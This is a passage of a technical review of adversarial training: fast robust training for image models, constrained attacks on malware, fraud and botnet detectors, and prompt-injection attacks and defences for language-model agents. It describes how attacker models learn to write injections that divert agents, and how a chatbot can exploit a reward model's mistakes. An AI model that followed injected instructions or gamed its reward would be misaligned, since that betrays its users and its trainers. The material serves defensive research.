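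Pan and Yao's conclusion that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD depends on which PGD model they are compared with. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model, raised PGD's robust accuracy by six points for about 1% more time. The fast methods in the benchmark also use it. LIET is still a good trade-off against averaged PGD, because it takes roughly 35 to 40% of the time and is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, slightly behind on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny-ImageNet.

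The older fixes now look less attractive. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD and was about two points less robust than averaged PGD. NuAT, which was strong on CIFAR-10, fell to 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet, about half of LIET's 19.88%. ELLE averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, as would be expected if one of its three runs had collapsed. Its average under 50-step PGD was 47.19%, so that attack did not reveal most of the damage.

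*SORA* tackles the need to retune by adjusting the step during training. It compares the image gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it, which the weight update can supply almost for free. If v is 1 when the gradient hasn't changed and lower when the loss bends, the longest allowed step is

α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v))

At a budget of 8/255, v = 0.9 allows the maximum of 16 levels, v = 0.5 allows about 10, and v = 0 allows about 5. Each colour value then moves by a random amount up to this limit. The method avoids extra passes by using a running estimate of v from earlier batches.

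On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run, so the adjustment hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, the limit kept changing, and the resulting model had 35.54% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. A search over settings found none that made the older methods work well on both datasets. This is perhaps the most important result on fast training for a developer with unusual data, because a method that succeeds on CIFAR-10 may still collapse on other datasets.

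Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights instead of the attack. Pan saved a plain single-step model and a running average of its weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, the plain model's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged model's accuracy against PGD stayed at 44 to 46%. Pan then measured training loss and robustness at small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss barely changes between the two sets of weights, training does little to move the collapsed weights back.

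To prevent collapse, Pan checks accuracy against ten-step PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy drops more than 8 percentage points below its best. Without this check, Pan's training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With it, none of the four collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack in about half of PGD's training time. A slightly later reset can fail. On one random seed, a threshold of 8 points gave 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and gave 7.94%.

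Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The remedy also fails for plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. In one collapsed run, accuracy on the validation images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would have missed the collapse. A weaker check is even less reliable, since accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% during a collapse in Pan's experiments.

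Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger. In this comparison, the trigger is the pattern of the training attack. Both could be true alongside Pan's explanation, which covers only how the weights move.

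Fast training appeals to a developer unsure of ε mainly because it allows more trials. The 55 passes needed to train five ten-step models would be enough to train 27 single-step models at different budgets. Testing could then take more computation than training. AutoAttack's query-based part may use 5,000 forward passes per image, for a total of up to 25 million if half of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images survive the earlier attacks. A 15-epoch single-step run on the 50,000 training images needs 1.5 million forward-backward passes. It makes sense to discard collapsed models with a short PGD test of ten or more steps and run AutoAttack only on the finalists. Pan and Yao's comparison and Pan's method both use only 8/255, so a developer has less evidence about which fast methods are safe at larger budgets.

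### What more computing power buys

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the opposite case, a developer with plenty of computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. Both B and E depend on image quality.

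The fits also show how to divide a larger computing budget between network size and number of images. With good artificial images, the best use of ten times the computation is a network about 3.6 times larger and 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest images, it is a network 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as many images, because extra bad images help less. Following such rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation and a network that needs 70% less computation to run.

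Their largest model used 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach about 74% AutoAttack accuracy, three points above the earlier record. They estimate that reaching human performance, around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, but the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for scaling alone to be practical. Better algorithms and architectures could change how accuracy grows with computation.

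These results all concern ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The protection extends to smaller ℓ∞ attacks but is not guaranteed for larger ones. For ℓ2 attacks, it is guaranteed only up to a size of 8/255, or 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Croce and Hein's results suggest that enlarging a model trained at one attack budget does little to protect it against very different attack types. Among their ℓ∞-trained models, the larger WideResNet-70-16 was more than 17 points better than the ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ attacks, but less than half a point better in union accuracy over the three norms. In MultiRobustBench, longer training even lowered the worst-case score. A developer who is unsure of the attack type will probably gain more from using spare computation to train against a second type than from training a bigger model against the first.

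### Fine-tuning instead of a full run

Fine-tuning is the way to add that second type with the least compute. With ten-step attacks, three epochs of fine-tuning take as much compute as 33 ordinary epochs, while a 100-epoch run from scratch takes as much as 1,100. For the ResNet-18, three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning gave almost the same union accuracy as E-AT from scratch. If someone else has already trained a robust model, fine-tuning it is a sound substitute for a full run against the three norms on CIFAR-10.

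Updating a model is a less certain substitute for retraining in other settings. In tests by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, retraining did better than updating, and the updates weakened protection against earlier attacks. Developers should therefore test the model against the original attack as well as the new one after every update. The saving in computation also depends on having a robust model to start from, so a developer with a small computing budget should look for a published one first.

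## Tests with attacks that must still work: malware, fraud and network traffic

Slightly changing every byte of a program, as an attacker might change every pixel of a photograph, stops it from running. Loan applications and records of network traffic must also follow fixed rules, and a company can reject a record that breaks them before it reaches a model. A pixel-style budget ε describes these attackers poorly, because it allows many impossible changes and excludes many possible ones. For example, malware authors can append large amounts of harmless data to a malicious program without affecting what it does. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) concludes that the usual assumption of small changes doesn't hold for malware.

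### Changing the numbers or changing the real object

A model receives a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from a program or transaction. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly. A real-object attack, which researchers usually call a problem-space attack, changes the program or transaction itself, and the software then recomputes the features. This computation generally can't be reversed, so a list of numbers that fools the model may not match any working program.

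Suppose someone applies for a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The monthly instalment follows from a formula, where r is the monthly rate and t is the number of months:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

This gives $332.14. A feature-space attack might find that the model approves the loan if the instalment is $300 and everything else stays the same. No applicant can produce that record, because the instalment would contradict the other three numbers. The applicant could ask for $9,000 instead, which lowers the instalment to $298.93, but that also changes the loan amount in the model's input.

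As a compromise, constrained feature-space attacks change feature values but enforce the known rules, for example that total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection. Their realism depends on how complete the rules are. For malware, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) repeats four stricter conditions from earlier work. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person, and the change must survive any processing before detection.

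### Building the rules into the attack

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test's results depend on how it handles rules. They trained a small neural network on Lending Club loan records to predict which borrowers would default, then attacked it with ten gradient steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on rescaled features. The table shows the number of altered records that changed the model's prediction without breaking any rule, averaged over three runs.

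| Treatment of the rules | Valid records that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 |
| Recompute the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 |
| Also change only fields that a borrower can influence | 2,832.3 |

The low count shows only that attacks that ignore the rules rarely satisfy them by accident. A tester who used only the first method would take it to mean that the model was nearly safe.

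Restricting the attacker raised the count in the last row because, without the restriction, about a quarter of the altered records broke other rules. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both cases. The unrestricted attack presumably broke those rules because it also changed credit-history fields that are linked to one another.

On a set of online card payments, the same restriction cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on fields that a fraudster can't edit. A developer may therefore be able to improve robustness by choosing features that attackers can't edit, without guessing ε.

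The counts include good borrowers whom the model predicted would default after the attack, an outcome no applicant would want. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that a budget on rescaled features does not measure what an attack costs in money.

### Adversarial training on constrained data

Zeng and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranks bad records above good ones. When the attack could change only editable fields, adversarial training raised this score from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on the card payments. The training examples apparently didn't have to follow the attack's rules, so examples that took little computation to generate helped against a more realistic attack here.

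*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more kinds of network. It used an attack, introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), that combines gradient steps that repair broken rules with a genetic search, which creates many variants of a record and keeps the best. The 2023 paper also included tests on credit scoring, phishing and botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers. The table gives robust accuracy in *TabularBench* before and after adversarial training, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

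| Network | Credit scoring | Phishing addresses | Botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.1 → 97.1 |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| STG | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in every case, but the table contains exceptions. On credit scoring, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy to 15.6% for STG and 0.0% for TabNet. The robust accuracies cover only the class that an attacker would disguise, such as phishing addresses, so they don't show how many legitimate addresses a model would block.

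On phishing addresses, the adversarially trained TabNet's robust accuracy fell to 0% at an attack budget of 5, ten times the usual one. A version that also trained on artificial records stayed above 40%. For models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules didn't predict robustness to attacks that obey them.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), a more recent credit study, reports less convincing results. It allowed changes only to fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, loan purpose and postcode. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Gradient attacks lowered an ordinary neural network's AUC from 0.903 to about 0.87. After training on these attacks, the network scored 0.952 to 0.959 on attacked applications,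 well above the ordinary network's 0.903 on unaltered ones.

A worst-case attack shouldn't make the task easier. The attack pushes defaulters towards the "fully paid" class, so the altered values may reveal which borrowers defaulted, much as single-step attacks on ImageNet revealed the correct label to the network. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of protection. Niewzwaag and colleagues also found that training on gradient attacks protected poorly against random extreme values, and a mixture of attacks gave the most even results.

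### When cheap unrealistic examples help

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on impossible examples, which are quick to generate, protects a model against realistic attacks. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack for one dataset from each of the three areas they studied. The last column compares the time needed to generate one example.

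| Task | Ordinary training | Training on cheap examples | Training on realistic examples | Realistic attack's time relative to cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.00 | 100 | 100 | 7.9 times |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.2 | 43.21 | 4.7 times |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 | 22,650 times |

For botnet traffic, the fast attack was PGD, and none of its examples obeyed the rules. For text, the fast attack misspelled words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaced words with others of similar meaning. For malware, the realistic attack altered real program files and ran them in an isolated environment to check that they still worked. This took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

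Training on more of the easily generated examples didn't close the gap. Increasing their number from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for malware, and training on misspellings for four times as long didn't match training on the realistic text attack. A version of the malware attack that obeyed known feature rules did no better, at 75.75%, so obeying those rules was evidently not enough to make the examples useful.

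Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the two kinds of attack move an example. For botnet traffic, both attacks moved examples in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.88 to 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved examples much further.

The two extreme results need some caution. The realistic botnet attack also uses gradients, so it shares some of PGD's weaknesses, and Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't check the perfect scores with a gradient-free attack. However, the botnet results in *TabularBench*, where the attack includes a genetic search, support the same conclusion. For malware, PGD attacked a substitute neural network, but the detector was a random forest (a collection of decision trees). This mismatch may explain part of the failure.

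The malware comparison also casts doubt on a result in *TabularBench*. Simonetto and colleagues found all their malware models robust even without adversarial training, using the 24,222 features that Dyrmishi and colleagues had prepared. The *TabularBench* attack changed features within a small budget, while the attack on real files produced much larger changes. The models may look robust only because the test was too mild.

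### Training on malware that still runs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained detectors that read a program's bytes directly. They used three attacks that preserve what the program does:

- In-place replacement rewrites instructions as equivalent ones.
- Displacement moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
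- The Kreuk attack appends bytes to the end of the file.

Full-strength in-place replacement took 4,424 seconds per program. At that speed, generating the attacks for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues sped up the code, stopped the attacks after a few rounds and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes. A pass then took one to ten days.

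Attack success was the share of 100 malicious test programs that evaded a detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs. The best models trained on a single attack reduced success from 90% to 5% for the displacement attack, from 26% to 6% for replacement and from 84% to 30% for the Kreuk attack. The test attacks had full access to the model and ran for up to 200 rounds, whereas displacement and replacement ran for at most ten rounds during training.

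Training on low-effort versions of an attack provided most of the protection. Training on a single round of displacement, which took 28 seconds per program, cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 30%. Training on random displacement that was not designed to evade the detector lowered it only to 78%.

Overestimating the attack budget did much more harm in these tests than underestimating it. Models trained on displacement or Kreuk attacks that altered at most 1% of the file gained protection against attacks of up to 5%. But when Lucas and colleagues included Kreuk attacks of up to 5% in training, the detector's success rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, and the attacks worked better than before.

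Training on all three attacks reduced their success rates to 14%, 13% and 21%, and the detector caught 91.2% of unaltered malware. It also raised accuracy from 23% to 49% against a set of file changes that training hadn't included, such as renaming sections.

Lucas and colleagues also tried Greedy, a proxy that takes little compute but overwrites the most influential bytes and leaves a file that won't run. It lowered the three success rates by 26, 16 and 36 points, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 86%. In this study, Greedy helped against working attacks, but it helped less and missed more malware than training on the attacks themselves.

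### Detectors that adapt to new malware

Malware changes over time, so companies have to keep updating their detectors. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector built to adapt to these changes by learning features that older, well-labelled malware shares with newer malware with few labels. They updated it with 500 samples from one month and tested it on the next, across five months of Windows malware from 2024.

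The study compared nine versions of the detector: one without a defence, six trained with PGD and two trained with MalGuise. MalGuise edits the program file, sending function calls through added code that does nothing and then returns to the original path. PGD changes the image that the detector makes from each program, and the study does not turn the altered image back into a working file.

The table shows five of the nine versions. The PGD versions here trained on attacked copies of both old and new malware. Attack success is the share of samples that evaded detection, out of the malware that all nine versions had caught before the attack.

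| Training | Success of PGD at 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on new malware | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

Neither kind of training reliably protected against the other attack. MalGuise training left the detector completely vulnerable to PGD. MalGuise succeeded on 10.2% to 15.0% of samples against the six PGD-trained versions, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. These rates varied so much from month to month that the differences mean little.

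Training with the larger PGD budget, 8/255, was clearly better than training with 2/255 against PGD at 8/255. Against MalGuise, which produces working files, it did better in two of three matched pairs and worse in the third. It also lowered detection of unaltered malware by about nine points in every pair. A developer who chose 8/255 as a general precaution would have missed more ordinary malware without a reliable gain against MalGuise.

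Training on attacked versions of both old and new malware helped the PGD defences a lot, but it made the MalGuise defence almost useless as a detector. Training on attacked versions of only the new malware kept detection near its original level and cut MalGuise's success rate by more than half. The type of detector mattered even more, since MalGuise succeeded over 90% of the time against a different detector that reads raw bytes.

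### Robustness to new kinds of change

McFadden and colleagues used Android malware to test directly what happens when real-object attackers gain new abilities. They gave attackers code fragments from harmless apps to insert into malware. Their own attack learns by trial and error which fragments to add, while an older attack, APG, greedily picks fragments for each sample. They trained seven detectors against each attack, then let attackers with full access try both attacks on them. The table gives the average share of malware that evaded detection.

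| Training | New attack | APG |
|---|---|---|
| On the new attack | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| On APG | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Training on the new learned attack gave better protection even against APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, because the learned attack tries many combinations while APG reuses the same few fragments.

They then repeated the training with only half the fragments. The better-trained detectors let through 8.7% of malware when the attacker had the same half, and 91.3% when the attacker had the full collection. Every added fragment came from a real app, so training on realistic examples doesn't by itself protect against a realistic change that the developer left out.

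Updating the detectors on ordinary samples also weakened their protection. Over three years of newer malware, the new attack succeeded on 0.1% of samples after adversarial training alone, but monthly updates raised this to 19.4%. Including attacked samples in the updates kept it at 0.6%. The attackers in this test reused strategies they had learned earlier, so the low figures don't show how the detectors would fare against attackers who also adapted.

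*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proposes monotonic detectors, which avoid the need to list every attack. In a monotonic detector, increasing a feature never lowers the suspicion score. Suppose a detector adds two points for each suspicious feature, subtracts nothing for harmless ones and raises an alarm at six. A program with three suspicious features triggers the alarm however much harmless code its author adds. This protects against every attack that only adds features, however many it adds. But the detector can't lower the score when it finds signs of harmless software, which may reduce accuracy, and an attacker who can remove suspicious features can still evade it.

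### Realistic attacks or cheap proxies

The main argument for proxy attacks is that they take fewer resources and less engineering. PGD is available in standard software, while a real-object attack needs specialist knowledge and a safe place to run malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports recurring problems getting the attack generators to work reliably. It also found that including correctly labelled adversarial samples in the training data reduced evasion.

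The case for training on realistic attacks is stronger for malware, where PGD training gave almost no protection against working attacks in two of these studies. For botnet traffic and some financial data, examples that take less compute to generate worked well enough to be a reasonable first choice. A developer without enough compute to train on realistic attacks can still generate a small set to test which situation applies. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that if the low-compute examples don't help at a small scale, more of them won't help either.

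If the proxy fails that test, the results for raw-byte detectors favour using a weakened version of the real attack. For testing, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents quick measures that identify the most robust detector in a group with about 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

### Limits of offline tests

In all of these experiments, researchers attacked stored samples with methods they chose themselves. The results can't show which methods criminals will choose, how often they will try or when they will give up. A fraudster may lose an account after a failed attempt, and a lender may ask for proof of income, but ε doesn't account for either obstacle. A success rate of 5% could mean little harm or a great deal, depending on how easily an attacker can try again.

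A deployed model is also only one part of a system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that changing a few bytes in a file could fool a single neural network on which Gmail's malware detection partly depends. Fairly simple defences raised the network's robustness by 75%, even against attackers who used a lot of computing power to train their own copies. The paper argues that researchers should look for attacks that cause a specific harm in a real system, because testing a model in isolation can miss weak points around it and safeguards that would stop an attack.

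## Tests on language models and AI agents

A malware author has to keep the program working, but an attacker prompting a language model can use almost any text. No norm measures the size of such an attack well, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while changing fifty may preserve it.

For AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email, the main concern is prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, hoping to divert it from the user's task. The agent usually needs the rest of that material to do its job, so it can't refuse everything suspicious. Developers therefore have to measure utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, as well as the attack success rate.

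### What replaces ε

Researchers usually limit how many edits a text attacker can make to an existing text, how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can add, how many attempts it gets per task, or, as in Hou and Liu's text test, how far a replacement word may differ from the original. None of these limits covers the range of strategies an attacker knows for getting a model to follow the wrong instructions. An attacker with two attempts and a new strategy may do better than one with 200 attempts and a familiar strategy.

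An attack can also examine far more texts than its stated edit budget suggests. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) allowed up to 512 editing steps. At each step the attack scored 256 variants and kept the best, so it could examine about 131,000 texts in total.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the attack PISmith, a language model that learns to write injections by trial and error, ten attempts per test example. Before the test, PISmith practised on the defended model, making 15 attempts at each of 100 examples in each of ten rounds, or 15,000 attempts in all. A limit of ten attempts per user would not stop an attacker who had already practised like this on a copy of the model.

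### Small success rates over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 250 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 22.1% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 91.9% | 99.97% |

A model that resists 99% of single attempts would thus almost certainly fail against an attacker who can try 800 times.

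Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success. Suppose one task in ten has a 10% success rate per attempt and attacks on the other nine never succeed. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 99.97% of tasks after 800 attempts on each, but the attacker succeeds on only 10%. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise p over time, and the formula then gives too low a figure.

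Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some tasks are easier to attack than others. Their best agent failed on 7 of 80 tasks within 800 attempts. If every attempt on every task had the same small chance of success, the median failure would have come after roughly 390 attempts. The actual median was 96 model queries. Most of the successful attacks apparently hit tasks that were weak from the start. A developer therefore has to test many attempts per task, because the risk from many attempts can't be worked out from one.

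### Which training attacks transfer

Tamber and colleagues studied models that score text, because failure is easy to define for such models. A reranker, for example, sorts search results by relevance, and an attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to the top. The team trained rerankers on several kinds of altered text and then attacked each one in several ways.

The table shows the average number of editing steps an attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512 steps, so higher is better. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises, so lower is better there. The last column shows the average quality of search results without an attack.

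| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Sentence injection success, % | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Character and word edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
| Injected text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2 | 61.9 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3 | 62.4 |

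Training on one kind of edit helped against other kinds, but not against injected sentences. Training on injected text almost eliminated successful sentence injections, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Combining both kinds of training with the embedding changes described below protected well against most of the attacks without reducing performance on clean inputs.

The pattern was different for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Training reward models on injected text raised the character and word edits an attack needed from 98 to 163. Developers can't assume that a transfer result for one kind of model will hold for another, even when both do a similar job.

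These figures also depend on the edit budget. Combined training raised the average number of gradient-guided swaps from 62 to 151, but the attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time within 512 steps, down from 97.9%. A test that stopped after 100 steps would probably have shown a much larger improvement. Tamber and colleagues warn that small budgets make models look more robust than they are.

Training a chatbot against a reward model acts as a persistent attack on that model, because it reinforces any answer that scores highly, including answers that exploit the model's mistakes. In one test judged by another language model, a chatbot trained with a hardened reward model won 46.1% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 39.9%. Hardening the reward model helped without anyone having to predict how the chatbot would exploit it.

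### Training on embeddings and internal activations

Searching for a harmful text is slow because an attacker can't change a word by 1%. But the model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. In a continuous attack, a developer uses PGD to alter those numbers slightly, as with an image. Tamber and colleagues used a single step from a random start, under an ℓ2 budget, and trained on the original and altered embeddings together.

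An embedding attack takes much less computation than a search for real tokens because it needs only a few extra passes through the network. Chen and colleagues estimate that even the fastest gradient-guided token search takes about one minute per example on a graphics processor, or about 320 hours for their 19,157 training examples.

Latent adversarial training makes the same kind of change deeper in the network, to the activations of its middle layers. These activations are thought to represent meaning more than exact wording, so one small change there could stand in for many different prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. The drawback is that ε is even harder to interpret here. An ε of 8/255 at least describes a visible change to a picture, but a distance between activations is hard to translate into limits on what an attacker can write. Many altered activations also match no possible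 text, so training against them may reduce the model's accuracy to protect it from attacks that can't happen.

According to Tamber and colleagues' review of earlier work, Xhonneux and colleagues applied PGD-style training to chatbots in 2024, which often improved robustness against several families of attack but reduced ordinary performance somewhat. MixAT, a 2025 method, combined paraphrased attack prompts with changes to the embeddings. The two techniques complemented each other, but ordinary performance often fell here too.

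In the text-scoring tests, embedding training gave better clean performance than ordinary training for both search models. It raised the number of character and word edits needed against the reranker from 122 to 168, a smaller increase than training on real edits gave. It left sentence injection almost unchanged at 20.1%. One likely reason is that the method alters existing tokens and never adds new ones. Chen and colleagues also tried using embedding attacks in training against prompt injection. They found the method faster but ineffective, and went back to searching for real text.

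### More injections, weaker protection

To train an agent on real prompt injections, a developer needs thousands that work. These usually come from a second language model, which is rewarded whenever one of its injections diverts the agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers should choose the attacker model that succeeds most often, using two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

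The researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an injected task. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and found 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each set of injections.

The test used 40 task pairs selected from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and three attacks absent from training. One attack used fixed injections. The other two, a tree search called TAP and a genetic search, revised the injection after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task. The worst-case rate, the highest of the three attacks' success rates, was 47.5% for the agent trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

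Those two figures come from one of four settings. He and colleagues used a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent copies actions that the original model took when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and is rewarded only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one. The table gives worst-case success rates in percent, with PIPETTE's own attacker in the last column.

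| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 points. The large gap for Qwen3-4B is 19 tasks against 11, but the other three gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks, and one favours PISmith. The results are good evidence that a larger collection of injections doesn't guarantee better protection, but weak evidence that PISmith's collection is generally worse.

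### Rewarding new strategies

He et al. attribute the result to repetition. Once an attacker model finds a strategy that works, the easiest way to earn more reward is to reword it for other tasks. A thousand working injections may then contain only a handful of strategies, and training on them mostly teaches the agent to resist those few. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so the attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same strategy.

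PIPETTE tries to measure variety in the strategies themselves. A language model reads each working injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A standard technique called dictionary learning then reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. When the attacker produces a new injection, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the existing list explains it, and the program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. The attacker's coverage reward is

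success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0. A working injection rated 4 out of 5 has an explained score of 0.75 and earns 0.25. If its strategy is entirely new, it earns 1. An injection that fails earns nothing, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense. The program rebuilds the list at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies on it, which stops the attacker from earning the reward again by going back to one. The attacker still gets the usual reward for success as well.

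To check for repetition, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's list explained a set of injections from a different source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's injections also led to the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings.

This doesn't prove that coverage caused the improvement, because PIPETTE's attacker also found the most injections (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and the attackers drew their samples differently. Quantity alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, though, since PISmith's collection was nearly as large and gave much worse protection under reinforcement learning. The scores are a weaker point, because they come from a language model whose ratings nobody has checked against human judgment.

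### Correcting individual tokens

The supervised agents in the table look safest, but many of them had become less useful. An agent that abandons its task whenever a document contains an instruction is hard to hijack, but it also completes fewer legitimate tasks. Supervised training with RL-Hammer's injections cut the share of clean AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%.

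Reinforcement learning usually preserved more utility, but its reward doesn't show which step went wrong. An agent gets zero for the whole task whether it follows an injection or ignores the injection but stops too early.

PIPETTE's defence adds two things. First, the agent learns to write out two checks before each action: whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned action serves the user's request. Second, training scores individual tokens. During training, unlike in deployment, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The program therefore takes the tokens the agent has just written and computes how likely the same model would have been to write each one after two different notes. One note tells it to ignore the injection, and the other tells it to obey. The token's score is

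log (probability after the "ignore" note / probability after the "obey" note)

If a token has probability 0.6 after the first note and 0.15 after the second, its score is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about −1.4 and training makes the token less likely. The program centres and caps these scores, then adds them to the signal from the overall result.

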